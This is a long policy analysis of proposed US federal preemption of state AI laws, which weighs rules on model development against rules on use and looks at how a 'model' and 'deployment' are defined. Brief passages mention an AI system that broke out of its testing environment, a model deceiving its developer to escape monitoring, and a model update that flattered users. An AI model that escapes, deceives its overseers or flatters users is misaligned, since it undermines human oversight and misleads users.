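Supporters also distinguish models from uses by the kind of harm they can cause. The worst dangers of a frontier model, such as help with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack, would threaten the whole country. Trahan put national security first among the threats she listed when she released the June draft. Federal agencies hold classified information about weapons that state officials seldom see, and an evaluator may need it to judge whether a model's answers would really help someone build a weapon. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, told a House subcommittee that national security and competition with other countries depend on a national AI framework. Houchin warned that fifty different state laws could leave the United States behind China.

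The security argument gives the federal government a strong claim to test models for weapons risks. It less clearly justifies excluding the states entirely, and both of the sponsors' own bills would let state attorneys general receive audit reports and sue developers. The argument also has little bearing on ordinary models, such as one that reads X-rays.

Harms from use are more often local and tend to involve subjects states already govern. State insurance regulators already handle complaints about rejected claims, whether or not the insurer used AI to reject them. A state medical board can discipline a doctor who relies carelessly on a diagnostic tool, and a state civil rights agency can investigate an employer whose hiring software gives older applicants lower scores. Andreessen Horowitz's roadmap would leave states free to enforce their laws on consumer protection, civil rights, children's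 safety and mental health, and suggests they might lead on insurance and education. Perault and Ramaswamy have no constitutional objection to a New York proposal that would make chatbot companies liable when their chatbots impersonate licensed professionals.

Few supporters would keep Congress out of these subjects altogether. Obernolte, for example, wanted Congress to protect children through separate legislation, according to his spokesperson in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026).

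The local argument is most persuasive when the deployer is a hospital, an insurer or an employer in the state. A chatbot company may be thousands of miles from its users and sell one product to all of them. Even then, varying an app by state usually costs less than varying a model. Chilson cites Idaho's law on conversational AI, which requires operators to make disclosures, protect minors and prepare for conversations about suicide. He argues that operators can comply through settings, filters and product design. A company cannot afford to train a separate model for Idaho, but it can show users there an extra warning for very little money.

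## The case for keeping state power over development

Most critics of section 121 accept that Congress should regulate frontier models, but they disagree about whether a line between building AI and using it can work. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) makes the fullest case that it can't, arguing that the people who use a model cannot repair it or find out what went wrong inside it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whose objection is narrower, would let Congress displace the states' frontier safety laws in exchange for equivalent federal duties, but he rejects a ban on every state rule about development. In July the sponsors largely met Bullock's objection by redrafting one clause, but ARI's is harder to meet.

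### What only the developer has

Americans for Responsible Innovation concedes that the division has "some intuitive appeal" but objects that only developers can change a model's training data and weights, and that only they hold the records of how they trained it.

The records matter because even developers cannot fully explain why a model gives a particular answer. If a model marks down older applicants, an investigator cannot find the cause by reading its weights and has to examine what the developer did, such as which text it collected, what it told the raters, and which tests it ran before release.

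ARI applies this first to civil rights. Few companies set out to discriminate, so a law that requires proof of intent rarely helps a rejected applicant. ARI exaggerates when it adds that the only evidence of unequal treatment is in records that developers control. An employer's own figures could show that its hiring tool rejects older applicants more often, but not whether the fault lay in the pretraining text, the raters' preferences or the software company's instructions, and therefore not who should fix it.

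Supporters of preemption can point out that section 121 leaves general civil rights law and common-law claims in place, so an applicant could still sue and ask the court to order the developer to hand over its records. This works only if the records exist, because a court can't make a company produce documents it never wrote. A state could solve that problem by requiring AI developers to record where their training data came from and how they tested for bias, but section 121 would probably block such a law, at least for work done before a model's release.

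The argument about workers is weaker. ARI says that the only way to fix a model that holds down wages is to change how the developer trained it, which would leave states with the blunt option of banning AI from employment decisions. But a state could also regulate how employers make those decisions, without regulating how developers train models. It could require a person to approve each dismissal, or forbid employers to set pay by guessing how desperate an applicant is for work.

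ARI's argument about children's safety concerns state laws requiring that chatbots be incapable of encouraging self-harm, and laws against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. ARI says that the only way to comply is to train the model differently. Neil Chilson replies that operators can comply by using settings and filters. Who is right depends on how well such measures work. Preemption would endanger more of these laws if ARI is right than if Chilson is, because a court might treat a rule that only retraining can satisfy as a rule about development.

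Artists would also lose some state protection. ARI argues that the only sure way to stop a model from copying a singer's voice is to train it not to, or to leave the singer's recordings out of the training data. Section 121 would not affect copyright infringement suits, which fall under federal law, but it would affect AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to post summaries of their training data. Those summaries could help artists find out whether a company had used their work. According to Roll Call, a document from Trahan's own office listed AB 2013 among the laws that the June draft would preempt, along with part of a California law on watermarking AI content.

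On catastrophic risk, ARI describes the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as laws on development "by necessity", since only developers have the information that those laws require them to disclose. Hardly anyone disputes this, and supporters of preemption cite the same fact as a reason to have one federal rule. The two sides disagree about what the states would get in return for preemption.

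### A floor or a ceiling

ARI objects generally that the June draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. A state law now sets a minimum, and any other state can go further. Under section 121, the federal duties would also be the most that any government in the country could require of a developer before release, apart from obligations under general law. ARI says those duties contain no substantive requirements for model safety, and it credits state legislators with holding technology companies to account during two decades in which Congress stalled.

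An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, cites nearly 100 measures in 38 states as evidence that legislatures found existing law insufficient for AI. The count is less relevant to section 121 than it seems, because the article describes the measures as responses to the "misuse and consequences" of AI systems, so many of them may be rules on use, which the draft would have left in place.

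Democrats in Congress also opposed the draft. The House Democratic Commission on AI said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) lists labour unions and consumer advocates among the other opponents. Bullock, who also criticised the preemption clause, thought the commission's remark was misguided. He asked which bill did meet the moment, since most earlier federal proposals had offered little more than consultations about voluntary schemes.

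He also disagrees with ARI about how much the federal duties are worth. The June draft would let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for the safety plans and model reports that developers publish. California's law has no comparable way to reject a document for poor quality. But Bullock partly supports ARI by identifying a gap in enforcement. The government could fine a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, yet it is unclear what would happen if the auditor found the precautions inadequate, and the developer might be free to ignore the finding. Trahan's office has indicated it may be willing to fix this.

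The sponsors answer the complaint about a ceiling by saying that the frontier laws would survive in federal form. Trahan's office called them "federalized", and Obernolte and Trahan's op-ed in Bloomberg Government praised many of the state efforts as "serious work" before arguing that AI's risks cross state lines. This reply addresses the argument about catastrophic risk but has little bearing on hiring bias or singers' voices.

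Supporters also stress that states would help enforce the federal rules. Under the July bill, any state attorney general who opts in could sue for fines, according to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. But under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a state's case would stop if the federal Attorney General sued over the same violations, and would resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits.

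ARI welcomed some of the July changes but still had several objections. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, its president, Brad Carson, criticizes the bill for letting the company that built a dangerous model decide whether to release it. The bill treats a developer's precautions as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Carson says Congress and the public should seriously debate whether to leave that calculation to AI companies, which have a strong incentive to release risky systems.

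The objection has some force, because under that test a developer could justify releasing a very dangerous model by predicting very large benefits. But the developer would not be the only judge. A licensed outside organisation would assess the largest companies, and the Commerce Department could halt a release that posed an imminent risk, a power that Carson credits. His complaint is also mostly about the strength of the federal rule. Section 9 would not obviously displace a state law with a stricter standard for release, although a developer could argue that the law obstructed the federal scheme, as it could with a state testing rule.

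### Bullock's exchange

In *AI Federalism*, Bullock gives the example of a trade in which Congress would protect whistleblowers at AI companies and require frontier developers to publish safety information. In return, it could preempt state whistleblower laws for AI and state disclosure laws for frontier models, including the matching sections of SB 53, California's frontier safety law, but nothing else. He calls this close to a one-to-one correspondence between the new federal rules and the state rules they displace. A more thorough federal scheme could justify displacing more.

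Bullock wants the trade because he thinks states cannot do the work well. His main example is the audit requirement in Illinois. The AI company pays its own auditor, and the statute requires only that the auditor be competent and follow generally accepted standards. Bullock expects auditors to compete for clients by being easy to deal with. A federal agency with the power to write detailed rules could license auditors, police their conflicts of interest and revoke their licences. Building such an agency takes years, so he wants Congress to begin before an emergency. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its model Fable 5, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public. Bullock cites this as an example of how the government improvises when it has no suitable law.

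He calls the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but concludes that, as written, it would do more harm than good because of section 121. He thinks courts would probably apply that section to many laws beyond the frontier safety laws, though he worries more about its effect on laws that do not exist yet.

According to Bullock, the legislators who wrote the frontier safety laws meant them as a foundation. As models improve and their risks become harder to deny, he expects states to pass laws that would have had no chance in 2026. Section 121 would preempt the development laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. Suppose that in 2028 scammers start using a popular voice model to impersonate people's grandchildren and ask for money. A state could punish the scammers and regulate the apps that offer the model, but it could not require developers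 to test before release whether a model can copy a voice from a few seconds of audio. The main federal duties would not require that test either, because they concern catastrophic risk from frontier models.

Bullock supports this with the history of electricity regulation. When electricity first reached American homes in the 1880s, companies had to generate it within a few miles of their customers, and cities did most of the regulating. Alternating current later made it practical to send power much farther. States became the main regulators from 1907, and in 1935 Congress took charge of interstate transmission and wholesale sales while leaving retail sales to the states. Nobody in 1890 could have drawn that line, because the long-distance market did not exist yet. Bullock makes a similar point about regulating airport noise, which no one could sensibly have assigned to the federal government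 or the states before there were modern airports.

A supporter of section 121 could accept the history and still favour a pause. Bullock grants that early regulation can push a technology down a bad path that is hard to leave, and that Congress is now so divided that it may struggle to preempt state laws one subject at a time. Both are reasons to act early and broadly. He answered in November 2025 that the state AI laws then in effect placed no significant burden on companies, so the harm from state overregulation was still speculative.

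Bullock fears that passing the draft could lock in a 2026 framework indefinitely. The ban's expiry after three years only partly answers this concern. A state could prepare a law to take effect the day the ban ended, but the main federal duties would expire as well. Anyone who wanted to keep the safety plans and audits would need a new act of Congress, and supporters of preemption would surely ask for another term of the ban in return.

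Bullock also makes a political argument. Parents' groups and other advocates care a great deal about state laws on children and chatbots, and the June draft put some of those laws at risk without offering children any federal protection. He predicted that if the sponsors limited the preemption clause to the frontier safety laws, most of the AI safety community would support the bill or at least stop opposing it, and that child safety advocates might do the same.

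### How equal the July exchange is

The FRONTIER Act tested part of that prediction. Its sponsors spent seven weeks revising the June draft and narrowed the preemption, according to a release from Rep. Trahan's office collected by Capitol Releases. The release also announced the support of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group. In another release from Trahan's office, Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy praised the revision for closing gaps and adding "new teeth".

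The new clause covers the subjects on which Bullock had been willing to trade state rules for federal ones, which he called a very reasonable compromise. The bill also indirectly follows his principle on whistleblowers. ARI complains that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, but state whistleblower laws are not among the subjects that section 9 displaces.

The bill's thresholds make the trade less equal than it looks from the list of subjects. A frontier developer would have to hire an outside auditor only if, over the previous three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The more demanding assessment by a licensed organisation applies only to far larger companies. Section 9, which limits state rules, has no such thresholds. A company that trained a frontier model after spending $600 million would have no federal duty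 to hire an auditor, and no state could impose a new one for catastrophic risks.

Few companies are in that position now, because frontier models cost so much to train, but the number could grow. The bill lets the Commerce Department raise the revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. Each increase would release some companies from federal duties without restoring the states' power over them. By contrast, if the department raised the computing threshold above 10^26 operations, states could again require audits for models below the new threshold, because those models would no longer count as frontier models and the bill defines catastrophic risk by reference to frontier models.

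Congress could fix this without giving up the exchange by limiting section 9 to developers that are subject to the federal duty in question. A state could then require an audit wherever the federal government did not. That would be closer to a one-for-one exchange than the July text, and it would answer part of ARI's complaint about gaps in oversight. Large developers would lose nothing, but smaller frontier developers could again face different rules in different states, the burden that supporters of preemption most want to spare them.

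### Cantwell's framework and the midterm elections

Congress can also regulate developers without displacing stronger state laws. It would set minimum federal duties and include a clause allowing states to require more. Federal law would then generally preempt a state rule only where the two conflicted. Developers would still have to follow several sets of rules, but a weak federal statute would not prevent a state from passing a better one.

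On 7 October Senator Maria Cantwell, who had fought the 2025 moratorium, published a plan for federal duties on developers. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) sets out six principles for legislation and executive action on catastrophic risks and other harms from AI. They include mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). Any of these could become a minimum that states may exceed or a ceiling that they may not. That would depend on the clause about state law in an eventual bill, since the principles themselves lack the legal force of such a clause.

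Supporters of preemption immediately saw that choice as important. Two days later, Londono (2026) argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a response published by the libertarian Cato Institute, that a federal framework could help consumers and industry only if it was "a unifying, preemptive statute". Londono cited other digital technologies, for which he thinks differing state rules proved costly and confusing. This argument applies at least as much to rules on use as to rules on development, so it does little to justify treating the two differently.

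Representative Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The wording of the new clause on state law will matter more than any summary of it, because the July summary made section 9 sound narrower than it was.

By then Democrats had won the midterm elections of 3 November, which strengthened the critics' position for the Congress that meets in January. Bullock had calculated a year earlier that a preemption bill needed seven Democratic votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, a delaying tactic that takes 60 votes to end. Each seat Republicans lose adds one to that number, so a clause as broad as section 121 is less likely to pass than it was in June. But Democrats cannot easily pass their own bill leaving stronger state laws in place, because it would need Republican votes in the Senate and the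 signature of President Trump, who wants a single national standard.

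## The case for preempting rules on use as well

Some critics also complained that Section 121 would preempt too little state law. According to PYMNTS's *Bipartisan AI Bill Is Getting Preempted by Bipartisan Resistance*, the law firm Covington & Burling found in July that many Republicans and industry stakeholders disliked the June draft because it left most state rules on AI deployment and applications in place. They want relief from state rules for both the businesses that use AI and the companies that train models. In March, the White House had proposed something closer to this.

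### What the White House asked of Congress

Trump's December executive order directed two advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, to prepare a national policy. The resulting White House document, *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is four pages of recommendations with no legal force. It calls for Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and lists three things states should not do.

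States should not regulate AI development at all, because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security. This position resembles section 121, but it has no definition of development and no expiry date.

Under the White House's approach, states should also not "unduly burden" people who use AI for something that would be lawful without it. Rejecting applicants for their age is illegal with or without software, so a state could still punish age discrimination by an AI tool. But an employer who reads applications by hand generally doesn't have to explain how. The hypothetical review law, which makes employers disclose AI scoring and have a person check each rejection, adds duties only for employers who use AI. Section 121 would preserve that law, while the White House's approach could preempt it.

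Much would depend on the word "unduly" in the White House's text, which would allow some burden but gives no way to measure how much is too much. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, a commentary from a Georgetown University research centre, omits the word when it lists otherwise lawful uses of AI among the areas that states should not govern.

The comparison with life without AI also works poorly for chatbots. Suppose a state requires a chatbot to tell users that it is not a person. The rule burdens a lawful activity, since two people can talk without any such duty. But the rule exists because one party is a machine, so what the law requires of two humans is not much help.

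Finally, states should not "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". Section 121 contains no such protection for developers.

The White House framework would let states keep their generally applicable laws, including those that prohibit fraud and protect children and consumers. States would also keep their zoning power over data centres and their control over how their own agencies buy and use AI. A Cato Institute commentary highlighted these exceptions and described the framework as a call for a constitutionally sound approach.

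The exception for children may be narrower than it sounds. It would clearly protect a general ban on child sexual abuse material, even when someone makes the material with AI. But a law written only for companion chatbots is not generally applicable, so it might fall outside the exception. In December, Trump had asked for a bill that would spare otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, whether or not they were generally applicable.

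### Allies who want different things

House Speaker Mike Johnson, Steve Scalise and three committee chairs immediately endorsed the White House framework, according to Roll Call's *White House AI framework calls for preemption of state laws* (2026). One of the chairs was Brett Guthrie, whose Energy and Commerce Committee later received the FRONTIER Act. In *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*, Zweifel-Keegan contrasts Guthrie's "laser focus on AI preemption" with the approach of Obernolte and Trahan.

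House Republicans were not united, though. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that Chip Roy, a conservative from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter".

Two days before the White House released its framework, Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, released a draft bill that would preempt conflicting state laws. It would also place a duty of care on AI developers, which Roll Call contrasts with the White House's warning against "open-ended liability". The law firm Alston & Bird also counts developers' liability among the main differences between the two plans. By June, Blackburn was negotiating with the White House over a package that would combine preemption with federal rules on children's online safety, digital replicas and age verification. Her spokesperson told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026)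 that the package was not "blanket pre-emption" of all laws on AI or child safety.

The R Street Institute's *Congress Has Fresh Chance to Address AI Governance* calls for federal governance of "interstate algorithmic activities", a phrase that covers a hiring tool sold nationwide as well as a model.

Writers at the Cato Institute also favour a broad federal role. One Cato Institute essay accepts that states may act on some matters within their borders, but treats most current AI debates as inherently interstate. Its main examples, computing power and model development, support a ban on state development rules at least as well as they support a broader ban. When the June draft appeared, the Cato Institute (2026) welcomed it as a sign that Congress saw a patchwork of state laws as the wrong approach, but reserved judgment on the details.

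Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, is more cautious. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026), written for the Washington Legal Foundation, he counts the survival of state laws on use among the draft's concessions but does not argue that Congress should override those laws too. He concludes that, with Congress gridlocked, a patchwork "seems inevitable".

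Jung also explains why the administration needed Congress. By late June the Commerce Department had not published its list of onerous state laws, and the Federal Trade Commission had not issued its policy statement, although both were due in March. The Justice Department had more success. It joined a suit by Elon Musk's xAI against Colorado's act on algorithmic discrimination, and a court blocked enforcement within days. But a lawsuit can attack only one law at a time, and the challenger has to show that the law is unconstitutional.

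Companies also disagree. The trade group NetChoice broadly supported the June draft, though it complained in Roll Call about audits and data-sharing. Anthropic, according to Jung, wanted courts to read any preemption narrowly and resolve doubts in the states' favour.

### Where the patchwork lies

The best argument for preempting rules on use as well is that businesses that only use AI would otherwise keep the same duties under state law. A bank with branches in twelve states, for example, might train no models but buy one AI tool to score loan applications, another to sort job applicants and a chatbot to answer customers. State AI rules might require it to notify borrowers, have staff review rejected applicants, check its tools for bias and tell customers that they are talking to a machine. These are all rules on use, so the bank would still have to follow them if Congress passed section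 121.

The subjects of state bills suggest that many businesses are in the bank's position. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* lists topics that the National Conference of State Legislatures tracks, including private-sector use, health care, elections, deepfakes, discrimination and consumer protection. Most of these topics concern what people do with AI. The trade publication Digital Health Insights reports that state legislators introduced more than 700 AI-related bills in 2025 and that at least 18 states had enacted substantive AI laws. These figures don't separate use from development, and a bill imposes no costs unless it passes.

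Supporters of broad preemption often point to privacy law as a warning. More than 20 states have comprehensive privacy statutes, and Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) argues that the differences among them hurt small companies most, because they have fewer sales to spread the fixed cost of compliance across. The post quotes Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, who says the statutes follow different models, which makes it harder to comply with all of them.

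The comparison shows how state laws can pile up while Congress fails to act. It is a weaker argument for the White House's plan, which contains no federal privacy standard, an omission the same post criticizes. General privacy statutes would probably survive both the White House's version of preemption and section 121, so the bank would still have to follow all of them.

The patchwork argument is right about where most of the rules are, but that doesn't show that Congress should remove them. Banks and employers already follow different state rules on many subjects, and they can usually vary a notice or a review procedure by state more cheaply than a developer can vary a model. The case for preempting use rules therefore depends more on how much compliance costs and whether the rules prevent enough harm to justify that cost.

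### Liability for what other people do

A law about use can also change how developers build models, which gives the industry a second reason to want more than section 121. Liability law is the clearest example. Sacks and other technology investors argue that broad liability would discourage investment in AI, according to Digital Health Insights. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reports that the industry praised the White House for asking Congress to preempt state laws on developers' liability.

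Suppose a state makes developers pay whenever a lender uses their model to discriminate. A developer may have thousands of business customers and know little about the instructions each one writes. It could forbid lending in its contracts, add a filter or train the model to refuse to assess borrowers. If it chose training, lenders in the other forty-nine states would also get the more restricted model, so the legislature would have changed a model used nationwide without passing a rule about training. A developer that publishes its weights has even more reason to choose training, because its most dependable precautions are the ones it takes before release.

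Rules that bind only deployers can have a similar effect. If a state required hospitals to use only diagnostic tools with published error rates for each age group, hospitals would ask their suppliers for those figures, and the suppliers would ask the model's developer. A developer that wanted the business might test the model differently or retrain it.

Many rules on use put no such pressure on developers. A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, gives the example of a school district's policy on when teachers may use AI. The policy affects only that school community and has no chance of changing how AI companies build their models. The developers' concern is most reasonable where the law makes them pay, or where a deployer needs something from the developer to comply.

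The White House would bar states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful conduct. This seems fair if, for example, a developer took sensible precautions and a criminal still used its voice model to impersonate someone's grandchild. But suppose the developer's own tests had shown that the model could copy a voice from a few seconds of audio, and it released the model with no safeguards. The victim could then accuse the developer of its own carelessness, even though a criminal carried out the fraud.

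It is unclear whether the framework would allow that suit. The White House wants states to keep enforcing general law, including negligence law, against both developers and users. It also wants to protect developers from penalties for what third parties do, and it does not explain which principle takes priority when the two conflict. "Penalize" could mean only fines and other punishments, or it could include damages. Bloomberg Government summarises the plan as shielding developers from lawsuits, which is closer to the broader reading.

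Under the broader reading, if an employer broke discrimination law by relying on a biased model, the developer could argue that the unlawful conduct was the employer's. The rejected applicant could still sue the employer, but the employer cannot fix the model. If a chatbot encouraged a child to self-harm, there might be no third party who had broken the law, in which case the protection would not apply.

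Some supporters of overriding state AI laws do not want to protect developers in this way. Stan described the duty of care discussed in the Senate talks as aimed at catastrophic risks. That duty could make a developer responsible for failing to guard against someone else's attack.

### Local harms and missing federal rules

Supporters of the split argue that harms from AI use are often local, which also supports the case against broad preemption. Several Republicans have made related arguments. Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas opposed the attempt at preemption in late 2025, stressing the states' role in protecting consumers while there are no federal rules, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports that attorneys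 general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, objected to the Federal Communications Commission's efforts to preempt state AI laws.

Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, called the prospect of shutting out willing enforcers for ten years "really, genuinely scary" in Michigan Public's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026). He was talking about the 2025 moratorium. His criticism applies less strongly to the White House framework, under which he could still bring fraud and consumer protection cases against AI companies but would lose some of the rules written specifically for AI.

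The harder objection is that Congress would remove state rules without replacing them. Even some supporters of preemption agree that Congress should replace the rules it removes. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) describes a consensus, formed after the fight over the moratorium, against preemption without a corresponding national framework. The Center for American Progress sets a higher bar, saying that well-designed preemption is narrow and often comes with strong federal protections.

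The White House plan meets even the lower standard only in some areas. It asks Congress to require age checks, such as confirmation by a parent, and features that reduce children's risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm. It also asks Congress to consider a federal law to protect people whose voices or faces are copied with AI. It proposes no rules on AI in hiring or lending. Because it opposes any new federal rulemaking body, existing agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration would have to take on more oversight. They would do so without new legal authority or dedicated money, according to Digital Health Insights.

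Supporters can reply that general law already forbids discrimination and fraud, so people have some protection even without special AI rules. That is a good answer when victims can tell that something has gone wrong, but a weaker one for a job applicant who never learns that software scored the application and so has no reason to ask how it works. State disclosure rules address that problem, and the White House plan could displace them without creating a federal duty to disclose.

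Congress could instead apply Bullock's exchange to uses, for example by requiring employers nationwide to disclose AI scoring and preempting only state rules on the same point. The bank would then write one hiring notice instead of twelve. But Congress would need separate agreements on lending, insurance, health care and every other subject it wanted to cover. Zweifel-Keegan reported in June that Thune, the Senate majority leader, had already warned that many senators were concerned about "not trampling state's rights".

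## When development ends in a model that keeps changing

Section 121 would divide state power at the moment a developer deploys its model. States could not write rules specifically for the developer's work before that moment, but they could regulate activities "upon or after" deployment. The scheme suits a model that a company trains, releases and then leaves alone, but many models do not follow that sequence. Developers retrain models that are already on sale and keep some models for their own staff. Customers retrain the weights that developers publish, and a model can become more capable without further training.

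Most of these cases depend on two definitions. The June draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) defines a model as the set of weights behind "a particular mathematical function" that turns inputs into predictions. Section 121 also has its own definition of deploying a model, which is making it available for use, copying or combination with other software. Unlike the definition for the draft's frontier duties, section 121's does not require the developer to make the model available to a third party.

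### A hosted model retrained after release

A developer that keeps its weights on its own servers can replace them overnight. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered users too much. Such changes matter more as developers shift effort to refining models after initial training, the trend heise online described.

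Suppose a company releases a chatbot model in January and fine-tunes it in June to answer questions about medicines more directly. Suppose also that a state requires developers to test every update for dangerous medical advice before customers receive it. The company is still the developer in June, because it chooses the objective and runs the training. Whether the June work counts as development depends on whether the new weights are a new model.

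Each update probably creates a new model if a model is nothing more than its weights, since different weights define a different function. The draft also makes anyone who fine-tunes an existing model the developer of "that fine-tuned artificial intelligence model", which implies that the fine-tuned version is a separate model. On this reading, every update has its own period of development, and section 121 would block the state's testing rule each time.

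But the developer could also be seen as having one model, which it deployed in January. The state could then regulate the June training as an activity after deployment. Another part of the draft supports this reading. To decide whether a model is a frontier model, the government would add up the computing used in the original training and in any later fine-tuning that the developer "applies to such model", as though it were still the same model. A model could therefore be below the threshold of 10^26 operations at release and cross it a few months later.

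A court would probably prefer the new-model reading, because section 121's stated aim is "uniform Federal oversight" of model development. If development ended at the first release, all fifty states could regulate a developer's training as soon as any version was on sale. But the new-model reading also has odd results. If a bank retrained its fraud-detection model every night on the day's transactions, the model would be in development each night and deployed again each morning, and a state could not write a rule specifically for the nightly retraining.

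### A model that never leaves the company

Suppose a developer trains a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software and only ever gives it to its own engineers, who use it to write code and help build the next model. Has the developer deployed the model?

Under section 121's own definition, the company has probably made the model available for use, because its engineers can use it. Courts usually apply a section's own definition over a general one, and they tend to treat a difference in wording within the same bill as deliberate. If section 121's definition applies, a state could require the company to keep records of what the model does on its servers.

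Other parts of the draft are less consistent. The frontier duties distinguish deciding to deploy a model from deciding to "internally utilize" it, which suggests that in-house use isn't deployment, but a few pages later the same section refers to "internally deployed models". The summary from Rep. Trahan's office also uses "deployment" for both. The draft can therefore be read as putting in-house models permanently beyond the reach of state rules, but that is the weaker reading.

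The stronger reading could put the end of development too early. Engineers try out a model throughout its training. If any use by staff counts as deployment, development could end as soon as the model can answer a question, and the ban would protect very little of the testing that it expressly covers. A court would have to distinguish trying a model out from putting it to work, a sensible distinction that section 121 does not make.

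Outside testers raise the same difficulty. The draft's general definition of deployment excludes giving a third party access to develop or assess a model, but section 121's definition does not. According to Bullock, the White House issued an order in 2026 calling for a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to evaluate frontier models' hacking abilities before deployment. Under a literal reading of section 121, a developer that gave the agency its model would have made it available for use, and so deployed it, before the evaluation began. A court would be unlikely to accept this reading, because the definition of development includes evaluation. The drafters could remove the doubt by copying the exclusion into section 121.

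These cases matter because a model can do damage without being released. The AI system that Representative Houchin described had broken out of its developer's testing environment. The June draft would require the largest developers to plan for catastrophic risks from in-house use, including the risk that a model gets around the people or software overseeing it. The July bill would make it a reportable incident when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

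The July bill also uses clearer terms. Its emergency powers cover "development, deployment, or internal use" as separate activities, according to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office. Whether in-house use counts as deployment would matter much less than under section 121, because section 9 preempts state rules by subject. Either way, a state could not impose a new duty to disclose catastrophic risks from in-house use.

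### An open-weight model that a customer fine-tunes

Suppose the hiring-software company stops paying for access to a model on someone else's servers. Instead, it downloads one with published weights and fine-tunes it on its clients' past hiring decisions. The original developer deployed that model by publishing the weights, since anyone could then use and copy them.

The hiring-software company becomes the developer of the fine-tuned version, so a state could not use a rule specific to AI models to make the company check the old hiring decisions for age bias before training on them.

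A state could argue the opposite from the draft's exemption for later activities, which protects state laws on what happens after the deployment of "an artificial intelligence model" without specifying which model. The company did its fine-tuning after the original developer had deployed its model, so the state could say that the exemption covers fine-tuning of any published model. The state would probably lose, because its reading would leave the sentence about fine-tuners with almost no effect, and courts generally avoid readings that make part of a statute pointless.

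It is harder to tell how much fine-tuning makes a company a developer. The sentence refers to a person who "fine-tunes or otherwise substantially modifies" a model's weights. This could mean that all fine-tuning is substantial, so a company would become a developer by training a model for an afternoon on a few hundred examples, or that only substantial fine-tuning counts. Engineers can also fine-tune a model by training a small additional set of weights, called an adapter, and leaving the original weights unchanged. A company that did this might deny having modified the model, though adding the adapter changes the model's outputs.

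Because the bar is low, two companies that sell similar hiring tools based on the same published model could face different state rules. Suppose one trains the model on 500 past decisions, and the other puts a selection of those decisions into the model's instructions as examples to follow. A state could write rules for how the second company chooses its examples, because that company hasn't changed any weights, but it probably couldn't write rules for how the first chooses its training data. A company could therefore protect its preparatory work from state rules by doing a little fine-tuning, whether or not the product needed it.

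Some developers offer fine-tuning as a service: a customer sends examples, and the developer's servers do the training. To count as a developer under section 121, a company must both set the training objectives and perform or direct the training. The customer would usually be the developer of the fine-tuned model, even though it never holds the weights. If the original developer's engineers helped choose the objectives, both companies might qualify.

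### New abilities without new weights

A model can also become more capable while its weights stay the same. Suppose a developer releases a model in March that only answers questions. In September it connects the model to a web browser and a program that runs code, writes longer instructions for it, and lets it work on a task for an hour instead of a minute. The result is an agent, a system that carries out tasks in many steps.

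The gain comes from a loop in which the model writes a command, the surrounding software runs it, and the result goes back to the model as new input. If code fails, the model receives the error message and can try again. More time helps for a similar reason, since the model can write out intermediate steps, compare several approaches and drop the ones that don't work. A test of the March product could miss what the September product can do, even if the testers made no mistakes.

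Section 121 is fairly clear about the September changes. They come after deployment, so states could regulate them, and adding the same tools would not make a customer a developer. The time limit is not one of the model's "parameters" either, because the draft's definition of a model covers only values calculated by a machine learning process.

Neil Chilson's argument in *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* is most persuasive here. He points out that state laws often use "development" to mean building AI software in general, including the tools and instructions around a model. The draft applies the word only to models, so it treats much of that activity as deployment. Bullock's account leaves out the word "model" in several places, and Chilson thinks this makes the preemption look broader than it is. But the distinction between models and systems doesn't settle the earlier cases, in which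 someone changes the weights and the dispute is about when, or how much.

Timing can matter for tools too. Suppose the developer had written the long instructions and connected the browser in February, before release. Development includes all the developer's acts "with respect to" a model before deployment, which could cover instructions and tools. The definition could also be read more narrowly, because all its examples concern objectives, weights or evaluation, and a browser is part of the system around the model. On the broad reading, a state could regulate instructions the developer wrote in September but not the same instructions written in February.

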